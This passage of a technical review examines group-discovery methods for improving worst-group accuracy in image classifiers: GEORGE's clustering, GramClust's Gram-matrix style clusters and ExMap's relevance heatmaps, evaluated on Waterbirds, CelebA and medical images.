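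5. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
6. Assign each validation example to one of the clusters found in the training data, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

The second step uses either UMAP or the "loss component". UMAP, a standard method for compressing data, gives each example a few coordinates so that examples with similar activations stay close together. The loss component is the part of the activations perpendicular to the decision boundary between the classes, a single number measuring how far an example lies on the right or wrong side of the boundary. GEORGE uses whichever gives the higher silhouette score, which was UMAP for a digit task and a skin-lesion task, and the loss component for Waterbirds and CelebA.

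Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by the loss component amounts to picking out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly got wrong. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they took this component from a network trained with much stronger regularisation than usual, because that spreads the examples further apart along it. The clusters for these two datasets therefore don't come from the standard classifier whose failures they are meant to reveal, though both networks have the same architecture and training data.

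Mislabelled examples also end up on the wrong side of the boundary. When Sohoni and colleagues mislabelled some training examples in the digits dataset, GEORGE still improved on standard training by 3 points, as long as small clusters were discarded and each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. They did not test this on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the training data, so even a little label noise would produce more wrong labels than that group has members.

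GEORGE uses Gaussian mixtures instead of k-means for the third step because the mixtures usually had better silhouette scores. A Gaussian mixture treats the data as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds and assigns each example to the cloud that most probably produced it. The clouds can differ in size and shape.

The fourth step looks for small clusters, which both kinds of clustering tended to miss. It keeps a smaller cluster only if the cluster has a minimum number of examples and a higher silhouette score than its members had in the original clustering. These conditions remove spurious fragments, which would make the lowest cluster accuracy unstable and too low. Sohoni and colleagues skip this step when each example is represented by a single number, because it produced strange splits. It therefore played no part in GEORGE's standard results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

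A NeurIPS reviewer called the clustering "somewhat intricate" and asked how much the results depended on its details. Sohoni and colleagues replied, without giving figures, that reasonable changes to the settings caused no significant drop in performance. They had chosen the number five by looking at plots of the clusters, without using group labels. Another reviewer asked how much computation GEORGE needs, since it trains two networks. It takes two to three times as long as standard training, mostly because of the second network. On CelebA, clustering took 17 minutes and training each network took about three hours. A developer who only wants to measure failures could skip the second network.

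### Silhouette scores and small clusters

GEORGE averages silhouette scores within each cluster and then across clusters, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one. Most software instead averages over all examples.

*Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, 2024) showed with synthetic data that this makes a big difference when cluster sizes are unequal. One test began with four clusters of 100 points, two of which overlapped, and both kinds of average gave a score of 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others raised the average over points by 41%, although the two overlapping clusters overlapped as much as before. The average over clusters barely changed. In another test, three clusters had 100 points and a fourth had 2,300. The average over clusters was highest at the correct number of clusters, four, while the average over points was highest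 at a wrong number.

Minority groups are small clusters, so GEORGE's choice seems right for its purpose. But Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Composite Silhouette* that averaging over clusters can give too much weight to noise in small clusters. They know of no general rule for telling a small real subgroup from noise.

A more basic limitation is that the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, because it compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour. GEORGE's search starts at two clusters per class, so it splits every class, even one without hidden groups. This is risky with the loss component, which can divide any class into easy and hard examples. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on a class with no hidden groups, and one cluster contains the hardest third of the class, including all the mistakes. Accuracy on that cluster is 70%, so a developer would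 wrongly conclude that the classifier is failing on a hidden group.

### Why a gap in accuracy implies some separation

Sohoni and colleagues argue that a classifier's features should reveal the groups it fails on. Its predictions depend only on the features in its last hidden layer. If two groups of the same class had identical distributions in those features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and that more of the group with lower accuracy lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

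They make this precise for two groups of equal size. Let the classifier's accuracy be x on the first group and y on the second, with x greater than y. If we split the class into correct and incorrect predictions, then

$$\text{share of first group among correct} = \frac{x}{x+y}, \qquad \text{share of second group among mistakes} = \frac{1-y}{2-x-y}$$

Both shares are above one half. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, they are 60% and 80%.

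The argument is sound, but much weaker for rare groups, where the same gap in accuracy gives much less precise pseudo-groups. Suppose the second group makes up 6% of its class, as blond men do in CelebA, and the accuracies are again 90% and 60%. Then 2.4% of the class are mistakes on the second group and 9.4% are mistakes on the first. The second group's share of the mistakes falls from 80% to about 20%, and 60% of its members aren't among the mistakes.

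The argument also does not show that the weaker group forms a distinct cluster. The group could be a slightly shifted part of one continuous cloud of points, with no natural boundary for a clustering algorithm to find.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, under stronger assumptions, inferred groups can be almost as good for training as true ones. The proof starts from a way to estimate the loss on a group without knowing which examples belong to it. For a group c within class y, they average the loss over all n_y examples of the class, with a weight for each example:

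$$\tilde{R}_c = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w(x_i, c)\, \ell(x_i, y), \qquad w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y)}$$

The weight is how common such an example is in the group divided by how common it is in the whole class. If a certain kind of photograph is three times as common among blond men as among blond people generally, its loss counts three times. On average, this weighted loss equals the true loss on the group, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows.

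Theorem 1 adds the problem of estimating these weights from data. It states that the resulting classifier's worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of about 1/√n, the same as with true group labels. The main conditions are:

- In feature space, each group has its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, different from that of every other group.
- The developer has access to that feature space.
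- The developer knows how many groups there are, and estimates their distributions with a particular algorithm from the theoretical literature.
- The loss and the classifier change smoothly, and the classifier's parameters are bounded.

A real network's features may violate the first two conditions. Sohoni and colleagues show that the architecture matters. The features of a small convolutional network separated the digits 0 to 4 well, while those of a fully connected network did not. The error bound in the proof is also divided by the share of the rarest group, so the guarantee is weakest for rare groups, which matter most.

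GEORGE as tested also differs in that it assigns each example wholly to one cluster instead of using these weights, because this worked better in preliminary experiments. Correct weights would remove dilution, since majority examples that look unlike the minority would get little weight. With whole assignments, every majority example in a cluster counts as much as a minority example, so the theorem does not guarantee that the lowest cluster accuracy is close to the true worst-group accuracy.

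A reviewer asked whether the theory was relevant in practice and suggested testing the convergence it predicts. Sohoni and colleagues added a simulation with Gaussian groups, in which the error of the weighted loss shrank as n^−0.507, close to the predicted n^−0.5. This confirms the formula when the distributions are known, but the reviewer was asking mainly about cases where they are unknown.

### Clusters with high recall and low precision

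For each group on which standard training does badly, Sohoni and colleagues report the precision and recall of the cluster that matches it best. They repeated the clustering with different random seeds, and the stated share of runs exceeded each figure below. The digit task is the one Garg and colleagues used, with most of the 8s missing from the training data.

| Dataset | Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
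|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Digits | The digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |

In every row, precision is well above the group's share of its class, so the clusters carry information about the groups. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, most members of each cluster belong to the majority. A cluster with the figures for blond men contains more than a third of all blond faces, and about six in seven of these are women. Someone looking through it for a common trait would probably not notice its connection to men. The digit clusters, which came from UMAP, are much purer, even though the 8s are by far the rarest group in the table.

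### How close the estimates come

The low precision suggests, by the dilution formula, that the lowest cluster accuracy will be too high. It was too high on Waterbirds and CelebA, but too low on the digits:

| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Lowest cluster accuracy | True worst-group accuracy | Error of the cluster estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% | +13.5 |
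| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| CelebA | Standard | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% | +16.4 |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% | +17.1 |
| Digits | Standard | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% | −1.6 |
| Digits | GEORGE | 97.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% | −2.2 |

The clusters worked well as a warning. A developer who saw 95.7% average accuracy on CelebA but only 56.7% on one cluster would know that the classifier had a serious problem.

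The underestimate on the digits arose because, in 60% of runs, GEORGE put some of the 7s, many of them written with a bar through the stem, into a separate cluster. The classifier was less than 90% accurate on these 7s, which is worse than on any annotated group. The annotation puts all 7s in one group, so this counts as an error in the estimate, but the clusters reflect a real weakness in the classifier that the annotated groups don't capture.

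On CelebA, the surprising thing is that the estimate for the standard classifier was not much higher. If the cluster with the blond men was the worst one, and its precision was 0.14, the formula gives

$$56.7 = 0.14 \times 40.3 + 0.86 \times A_{\text{rest}}, \qquad A_{\text{rest}} \approx 59.4$$

The classifier was therefore only about 59% accurate on the blond women in this cluster. If it had been 95% accurate on them, the cluster's accuracy would have been 87%, and the estimate would have been 47 points too high. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a precision measured on training data to other data and assumes that the men in the cluster are typical. The second assumption makes little difference, because even if the classifier was right about every blond man outside the cluster, its accuracy on the women inside would be about 61%.

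The estimate is closer to the accuracy on blond men than the cluster's precision suggests, because clustering by the loss component groups them with other faces that are also hard for the classifier. The estimate therefore describes hard blond faces in general. Most of these are women, so the estimate's error depends on how hard those women are to classify.

### Do the estimates change when the classifier improves?

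Model selection depends on differences between classifiers, so the changes in accuracy from standard training to GEORGE matter as much as the accuracies themselves. On CelebA, true worst-group accuracy rose by 13.4 points and the lowest cluster accuracy by 14.1. On Waterbirds, true worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9 points, but the lowest cluster accuracy rose by only 1.5.

The close agreement on CelebA is less reassuring when we separate the men from the women in the cluster. Blond men make up only 14% of the cluster (a precision of 0.14), so the improvement on them accounts for only about 2 of the 14.1 points. The other 12 come from women, on whom accuracy would have risen from about 59% to 74%. The estimate tracked the true figure because the new classifier improved by about the same amount on hard faces of both sexes. If training had helped only the men, the estimate would have risen by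 about 2 points.

GEORGE's clusters may not have caused this improvement. Its second network used much stronger regularisation than the standard classifier. Sohoni and colleagues also ran group DRO with the two classes as groups and with random groups, and they note that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these. Evidently, worst-group accuracy on CelebA can rise without meaningful groups.

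On Waterbirds, the same calculation suggests that accuracy on the majority birds in the worst cluster fell by about a point, which cancelled part of the gain on the minority. This assumes that waterbirds on land were the worst group and that the same cluster was the worst for both classifiers. A gain of 1.5 points is hard to detect. Judging by the spread Sohoni and colleagues report over ten runs, a developer who compared one standard classifier with one GEORGE classifier would see the standard one score higher roughly three times in ten.

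The Waterbirds estimate for GEORGE also differs between versions of the paper. In the conference proceedings, Sohoni and colleagues reported 93.5%, which is 17 points above the true accuracy of 76.2% and nearly 17 points above the estimate for standard training. By December 2020 they had revised the estimate to 78.3%, with the true accuracy unchanged. The revised figure is a good estimate of GEORGE's accuracy but a bad estimate of its improvement over standard training, which the original figure estimated well. Figures in this section come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

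### Choosing checkpoints on Waterbirds

A more direct test of model selection is to train GEORGE once and pick the checkpoint by different validation scores. Sohoni and colleagues did this on Waterbirds with two versions of the validation set. The original has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class. The other gives minority photographs less weight, so that each group's share matches its share of the training data.

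| Training | Validation score used to pick the checkpoint | Worst-group accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average accuracy, training proportions | 63.3% |
| Standard | Average accuracy, balanced | 60.7% |
| Standard | True worst-group accuracy | 68.8% |
| GEORGE | Lowest cluster accuracy, training proportions | 76.2% |
| GEORGE | Lowest cluster accuracy, balanced | 83.3% |
| GEORGE | True worst-group accuracy | 83.8% |

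With the training proportions, selection by clusters did 7.6 points worse than selection by true labels, but with the balanced set it did only half a point worse.

Dilution explains this well. A cluster that contains 91% of waterbirds on land with a precision of 0.19 must also contain about 20% of waterbirds on water. If the two backgrounds were equally common, the same cluster would have a precision of about 0.82, and precision for landbirds on water would rise from 0.33 to 0.90. Precision would rise because the validation set has more minority examples, not because the clusters are better. In the proceedings version, Sohoni and colleagues also report that without the reweighting, the worst-group accuracy estimated from the clusters was within 2 points of the true value for both standard training and GEORGE.

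Sohoni and colleagues argue that training and validation data often have different group proportions in practice. That may be so, but a developer who doesn't know the groups cannot arrange for the validation set to contain more of the rare ones. The result with training proportions is therefore the better guide to an ordinary validation set. Even that result is somewhat optimistic, because they gave the minority photographs less weight instead of removing some, so the accuracy on them was less noisy than it would be in a set that was actually skewed.

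Sohoni and colleagues do not report GEORGE with checkpoints picked by average accuracy, or standard training with checkpoints picked by clusters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clusters help with selection. GEORGE's 22-point lead over standard training on the balanced set combines better training with better selection. When both methods use true labels for selection, GEORGE still leads by 15 points, so most of the lead comes from the training, including its different regularisation.

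On CelebA, selection by clusters gave 53.7% and selection by true labels gave 54.9%. A better validation score could hardly have helped there, because none of the checkpoints was good. For both datasets, Sohoni and colleagues took the other hyperparameters from Sagawa and colleagues' earlier work, so they used the cluster score only to choose among checkpoints of one training run, which is easier than choosing between runs with different settings.

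### Features from another network

GEORGE did much better on CelebA when Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's own features with BiT embeddings and clustered them with k-means, without UMAP. Each embedding consists of the 2,048 last-layer activations of a network that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of images.

The precision of the best cluster for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, while its recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Among faces without blond hair, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy after group DRO rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that Sohoni and colleagues reached with true group labels. Training therefore benefited greatly from more precise clusters, even though the best one missed about a third of the blond men.

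The estimates also improved, but they were now too low. The lowest cluster accuracy was 33.9% for the standard classifier, against a true 40.3%, and 83.3% for the new one, against a true 87.3%. Dilution cannot explain the 33.9%. If 93% of the faces in a cluster were typical blond men, and the classifier got 40.3% of them right, the cluster's accuracy would be at least 37.5%, even if the classifier got all the women wrong. Either the men in the cluster were harder to classify than the men outside it, or another cluster had the lowest accuracy.

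The precision and recall for BiT also changed after publication. The proceedings version gives 0.15 and 0.98, almost the same as for the classifier's own features, which wouldn't explain the jump in worst-group accuracy. The revised figures explain it much better.

On the other datasets, BiT embeddings gave worse clusters and worse classifiers than the standard version of GEORGE. On the digits, clustering the BiT embeddings never separated the 8s into their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that those tasks need features learned for the task. A developer would therefore have to choose between the two kinds of features for each new dataset. Choosing by silhouette score would give the wrong answer on CelebA, where the BiT clusters were far better, because BiT clusters scored much lower than clusters of the classifier's own features on every dataset.

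One likely reason is that silhouette scores are not comparable between representations with very different numbers of dimensions. Distances between points tend to become more alike as dimensions are added, which lowers the score for the 2,048-dimensional representation. A one-dimensional representation such as the loss component can score highly because its values form tight, well-separated clusters, even if those clusters do not match the groups. The score can help choose the number of clusters within one representation, but a high score does not show that the representation contains the feature that distinguishes the groups.

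Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small validation set with group labels to choose between clusterings. This would probably work, but the developer would need to know which groups to label, and could also use those labels to select the model directly.

### A group that nobody had labelled

The skin-lesion task is the best evidence that clusters can reveal an unknown group. The classifier must tell malignant lesions from benign ones in a public collection of 23,906 images. A brightly coloured patch appears next to the lesion in 48% of the benign images, which makes those images very easy to classify. They all come from a single source, so the patch is an unstable feature, much like the hospital markers in chest X-rays.

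GEORGE separated benign images with a patch from those without one almost perfectly. It often split the benign images without a patch into several clusters, so the best single cluster contained only 59% of them. When Sohoni and colleagues merged these clusters, precision was above 0.99 and recall above 0.97. Recall for the best single cluster therefore understates how well GEORGE separated this group.

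In 70% of runs, at least 77% of the images in one of the clusters without patches showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. Sohoni and colleagues had not been looking for this group, but noticed it when they inspected the clusters. They then confirmed it from the records of how each diagnosis had been made, so the finding does not depend on anyone's reading of a few sample images.

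The classifier did worst on the biopsy cases. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, was 0.957 over all benign images, 0.922 for those without a patch and 0.875 for the biopsy cases. The lowest AUROC on any cluster was 0.893, which is closer to the figure for the biopsy cases than the 0.922 found by dividing the images by patch. In the other 30% of runs, however, there was no distinct biopsy cluster for a developer to inspect.

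Finding the group did not help fix the problem. After training with GEORGE, the AUROC was 0.876 for biopsy cases and 0.912 for images without a patch. Group DRO with the true patch labels did no better than standard training either. In reply to a reviewer, Sohoni and colleagues wrote that a model can fail on a group because the group is too rare in the training data, which group DRO can correct, or because it is inherently hard, which only a more capable model or better data can correct. Lesions that doctors could not diagnose by eye are plausibly inherently hard.

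They conclude that a clinic should set the classifier's decision threshold separately for different clusters. They warn that a single threshold could miss cancers. But the biopsy group contains only benign lesions, so its low AUROC points more directly to false alarms.

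## Clustering by image style and by explanation heatmaps: GramClust and ExMap

On CelebA, GEORGE's cluster for blond men consisted mostly of women until Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's own features with those of another network, so the choice of what to cluster can matter a great deal. GramClust (2022) replaces last-layer features with the visual style of each image, and ExMap (2024) replaces them with heatmaps of which pixels contributed to the classifier's prediction. Style is a property of the image, whether or not the classifier uses it. ExMap's heatmaps depend on the classifier, so they should be better evidence of what it relies on, but they mostly show a feature's location and don't identify the feature.

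### Gram matrices and style

In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) point out that many known unstable features are visual, such as backgrounds, textures or camera characteristics. They capture these features with Gram matrices.

Each layer of a convolutional network lays a grid over the image and gives every position on the grid one number per channel, where each channel responds to a particular visual pattern. For an image x and a layer l with M_l positions and C_l channels, let φ_l(x) be a table with one row per position and one column per channel. The Gram matrix is

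$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{M_l}\, \phi_l(x)^{\top} \phi_l(x)$$

The Gram matrix's entry for two channels is the product of their activations, averaged over all positions, so it is large when the two patterns tend to occur in the same places. If one channel responds to ripples and another to leaves, a photograph of a lake has a large entry for ripples paired with themselves, and a photograph of a forest has a large entry for leaves paired with themselves. Because the matrix averages over positions, it barely changes if the lake moves from the top of the photograph to the bottom. It therefore roughly captures the image's style, meaning its textures and colours without its layout. Style-transfer programs alter a photograph until its Gram matrices match those of a painting. Backgrounds tend to dominate the average because they fill most of the image.

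### How GramClust forms its groups

The procedure has six steps:

1. Take VGG-19, an older image network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs, and train it on the task for one pass through the data.
2. Compute each training image's Gram matrix at the layer conv5_1, near the end of the network, and scale it to a standard length.
3. Compress the matrix with a random projection, which shortens it from 262,144 numbers to around a thousand while nearly preserving the distances between images.
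4. Run k-means with two clusters on all images together, whatever their class.
5. Combine clusters with classes, which gives four pseudo-groups in a two-class task.
6. Train a different network, a ResNet-50, with group DRO on the pseudo-groups.

The first step is short because networks tend to learn easy unstable features early. GramClust then assigns the validation images to the same clusters and chooses hyperparameters by pseudo-worst-group accuracy.

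TOFU and GEORGE instead cluster each class separately. Clustering all images together makes rare groups easier to find, as long as both classes share the unstable feature. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the waterbirds are on land, but 74% of all the birds are, so k-means does not have to find a tiny cluster. Similarly, men make up 6% of the blond faces in CelebA but 42% of all faces. The risk is that the images may differ most by class. The clusters would then match the classes, and combining clusters with classes would reveal no new groups.

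### How well the clusters match the backgrounds

Roburin and colleagues compared the clusters with the annotated backgrounds on the Waterbirds validation set. With features from conv5_1, 93.41% of images were in the cluster that corresponded to their background, compared with about 50% expected from random assignment. Deeper layers matched the backgrounds better than shallow ones, and conv4_1 and a combination of five layers did almost as well as conv5_1. On CelebA, conv5_1 again gave the best match with the annotated attribute, gender.

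They present GramClust as needing no group labels, but they used this comparison with true labels to choose conv5_1. A developer could copy that choice for a similar task but could not check it on data with another kind of bias.

As with GEORGE, precision would be lower on skewed data than on the balanced validation set. If the clusters are right about 93.4% of the images in every group, the pseudo-group for waterbirds on land would have a precision of 93.4% in the validation set. In the training set, it would contain about 52 waterbirds on land and 70 on water, a precision of 43%. That is still more than twice GEORGE's 19%. But if a classifier is 98% accurate on waterbirds on water and 60% accurate on those on land, its accuracy on the pseudo-group would overstate its accuracy on waterbirds on land by 2.5 points in the balanced data and by almost 22 points in the skewed data.

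Some of the mismatches may be annotation errors. Among the images that GramClust put in the wrong cluster, Roburin and colleagues found "water" backgrounds full of vegetation and "land" backgrounds with a lot of visible water. They suggest this is why GramClust reached 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with the 83.9% they got from group DRO with the annotated groups. But this comparison is weak, because Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% with group DRO.

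### Choosing hyperparameters by the discovered groups

Roburin and colleagues trained GramClust with several strengths of regularisation and several learning rates, and scored each setting on the validation pseudo-groups. They compared the winner with a version that used hyperparameters chosen with true group labels:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, true labels guide the choice | Test accuracy, pseudo-groups guide the choice |
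|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| COCO-on-Places | 72.4% | 73.2% |

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are worst-group accuracies. COCO-on-Places consists of images of everyday objects pasted onto scenes, and its figures are average accuracies on test images with random backgrounds.

The pseudo-groups did at least as well as the true labels on every dataset, but the hyperparameters for Waterbirds and CelebA came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had tuned them for group DRO with true groups. Nobody used true labels to choose among the GramClust runs, and doing so might have given a better result than either reported one.

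On Waterbirds, the pseudo-groups picked exactly the setting that Sagawa and colleagues had found, with a pseudo-worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. That setting also had the highest average accuracy of the nine, 86.4%, so a developer could have found it without any clusters. CelebA, with its skewed validation set, is more informative:

| Regularisation strength | Learning rate | Average accuracy | Pseudo-worst-group accuracy |
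|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 94.6% | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 93.7% | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 89.1% | 85.0% |

Selecting by average accuracy would have picked the second setting, which was by far the worst on the pseudo-groups. Its true worst-group accuracy is unknown but was probably poor too. The experiment shows that the clusters can reveal a bad setting, but it doesn't show that they can rank good ones, because the other three settings differ by only one point on the pseudo-groups.

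These results also allow a rough comparison of pseudo-worst-group accuracy with true worst-group accuracy. For the selected models, pseudo-worst-group accuracy on validation data was 4.5 points below true worst-group accuracy on test data for Waterbirds and 5.7 points above it for CelebA. Chance could account for gaps of this size, because the validation sets contain only 133 waterbirds on land and 182 blond men. For comparison, GEORGE's estimate for its own CelebA classifier was 17 points too high.

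### Does the classifier use the style?

GramClust does not directly show how accurately a classifier's own unstable features reveal groups, because it computes Gram matrices from a VGG-19, while the classifier a developer would deploy is a ResNet-50. The matrices also include every channel, whether or not it affects the prediction. However, networks trained on the same data often learn the same unstable features, and the VGG-19's short training may favour those that predict the label. Roburin and colleagues did not test whether this training matters, for example by clustering the features of a VGG-19 that had not been trained on the task.

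Their comparison of different features suggests that style is informative. With the same hyperparameters, clustering the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 gave 53.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 77.9% for Gram matrices. But the ResNet-50 figures are identical to GEORGE's published results, and GEORGE also forms its clusters differently, so the features may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison is with the mean and variance of each VGG-19 channel, which leave out how channels vary together. These reached 69.8% on CelebA but matched the full Gram matrix on Waterbirds (85.3%), so a simple summary of each channel seems to be enough to tell land from water.

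Style can also be the stable feature. In recognising a skin disease, for example, texture may be what the classifier should use. GramClust would still cluster by texture, and group DRO would then push the classifier away from it. Lin and colleagues identified this problem using coloured digits, and GramClust avoids it only if the developer is right that style is unstable.

GramClust may also struggle with small objects, such as the hospital markers in chest X-rays. For a photograph of standard size, conv5_1 has a grid of 196 positions, so an object that covers four of them contributes to only 2% of the average. Unless its activations are very strong, k-means will probably split the images by something larger. GramClust would also have trouble with a bias that consists only of an object's position, since the Gram matrix discards position. Roburin and colleagues tested GramClust on backgrounds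 and gender, but not on a small object.

### Relevance heatmaps

A small object is much easier to see in a heatmap that shows which pixels mattered to the classifier. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, CVPR 2024) clusters such heatmaps. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the network's score for its predicted class back to the pixels.

At each layer, a neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If z_kl is the activation of neuron k times the weight of its connection to neuron l in the next layer, then the relevance of k is

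$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{z_{kl}}{\sum_{k'} z_{k'l}}\, R_l$$

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. In this basic form, the relevances in each layer, including the pixels, add up to the original score. ExMap's version adds small adjustments to keep the division stable.

On a Waterbirds photograph, relevance concentrated on the lake rather than the bird suggests that the classifier used the background. Pixels that had no effect on the score get no relevance, whereas last-layer features can contain information that the classifier ignores.

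### Spectral clustering and the eigengap rule

Chakraborty and colleagues shrink the heatmaps and group them by spectral clustering, following SpRAy, an earlier method that Delzer and Bender tested in 2026. Spectral clustering links the heatmaps in a network, with stronger links between more similar heatmaps. It computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes these links. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, which place heatmaps in the same tightly linked cluster close together.

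The eigenvalues can also be used to estimate the number of clusters. If the heatmaps form three clusters with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues are zero. If the clusters are weakly linked, the three smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fourth is clearly larger. The eigengap rule therefore sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and counts those before the largest jump. If they begin 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.35 and 0.40, the rule gives three clusters. ExMap uses only the ten smallest eigenvalues. Unlike the silhouette score, the rule can in principle return a single cluster. It does not use the classifier's accuracy, so it may divide heatmaps by where the bird sits in the frame.

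Chakraborty and colleagues tried clustering each class separately (L-ExMap) and clustering all heatmaps together before combining the clusters with the classes (G-ExMap). They report results only for G-ExMap because it worked better. GramClust uses the same design as G-ExMap, with the same advantage for rare groups.

The choice of clustering algorithm made almost no difference on Waterbirds, where k-means gave 92.5% worst-group accuracy and spectral clustering 92.6%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that k-means was not sensitive to the number of clusters as long as there were enough of them.

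### Heatmaps compared with features

ExMap needs a way to use its pseudo-groups, and the main experiments use deep feature reweighting. This method keeps a standard classifier's features and retrains only its last layer, on a sample of the validation data with equal numbers from each group. ExMap chooses the regularisation strength for the new layer by pseudo-worst-group accuracy on held-out parts of this sample. The table gives true worst-group accuracies on test data, with the last layer retrained on three kinds of groups:

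| Dataset | Standard training | Clusters of features | Clusters of heatmaps (ExMap) | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

In UrbanCars, the classifier separates city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car are unstable features.

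Clustering heatmaps works better than clustering features on every dataset, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. ExMap's lead over GEORGE's original results (76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA) therefore comes mostly from replacing group DRO with last-layer retraining, not from clustering heatmaps.

The 92.5% on Waterbirds is especially weak evidence that the clusters are good, because the validation set is balanced and even random clusters would give a retraining sample with balanced backgrounds. CelebA is a better test, since a random sample of blond faces there would be only about 6% men. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test random clusters on either dataset.

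Heatmaps had a much larger advantage when both unstable features in UrbanCars were present at once. After standard training, accuracy on cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object was 69.0 points below average accuracy. Retraining reduced this gap to 63.4 points with feature clusters, 30.7 with heatmap clusters and 14.2 with true groups. Heatmaps probably helped more because the background and the object occupy different parts of the image, so heatmaps can separate them even where features mix them.

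Another experiment used ExMap's pseudo-groups to choose settings for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice then reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% when true group labels were used. Tuning it for average accuracy instead lowers worst-group accuracy by 24 points, and the pseudo-groups recovered all of that loss. However, the experiment covered only one dataset, and its validation set is unusually favourable.

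### How well the heatmap clusters match real groups

Chakraborty and colleagues give no numerical measure of how well the clusters match the annotated groups. Their plot of the UrbanCars clusters shows both the majority and minority groups, and they note that ExMap need not find the true number of groups. They also do not report pseudo-worst-group accuracies, so their results do not show how close these come to the true worst-group accuracies.

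Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, later measured the match on three collections of medical images. For each collection they took the attribute along which their own classifier's accuracy varied most, and measured how well different clusters agreed with it:

| Images | Attribute | ExMap's agreement | Agreement of clusters based on images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | Age | 37.4% | 37.6% |
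| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Direction of the X-ray beam | 84.2% | 72.2% |

Heatmaps helped only on the chest X-rays. Even there, ExMap's clusters had a normalised mutual information of 0.33 with the attribute, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

These figures may be somewhat unfair to ExMap, because the attributes are those on which Li and colleagues' own classifier failed. ExMap should not be expected to find age groups if the classifier it is applied to did not rely on age. Li and colleagues' method agreed much better with the attributes on the retina photographs and skin lesions (83.3% and 81.7%), but it learns to predict them from a small labelled set.

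The clusters also made the classifier's performance look far more unequal than it was. On the chest X-rays, Li and colleagues report a performance gap between subgroups of 6.3 points when images are grouped by the true attribute and 63.1 points when they are grouped by ExMap's clusters. Clusters based on images alone had an even larger gap (81.3 points), so the heatmaps are not the cause.

ExMap did better on the digit task with missing 8s. Garg and colleagues ran the published code and got a worst-group accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 93.9% for standard training and 97.1% for last-layer retraining with true validation labels. On the skin-lesion task from GEORGE, ExMap's AUROC was 0.957, the same as for standard training. This is weak evidence against its clusters, since retraining with true labels did not help either. Garg and colleagues copied the original figures for Waterbirds (92.5%)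 and CelebA (84.4%), so their paper does not independently confirm them. Neither Garg and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested GramClust.

### What heatmaps cannot separate

ExMap explains the classifier's own predictions, so it comes closer than GramClust to finding features the classifier relies on. But those features may be stable. Heatmaps will differ if a classifier correctly recognises some birds by their beaks and others by their wings, or if it finds the same beak on the left of one photograph and on the right of another. Chakraborty and colleagues also acknowledge that ExMap has trouble when people or other birds appear in the photograph with the bird.

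The clusters may also reflect the prediction itself. ExMap computes each heatmap for the predicted class, and heatmaps for "waterbird" may look different from heatmaps for "landbird". If the clusters match the predicted class, combining them with the true class separates correct predictions from mistakes. The original classifier's lowest group accuracy would then be close to zero by construction, as on the mistake set in Just Train Twice.

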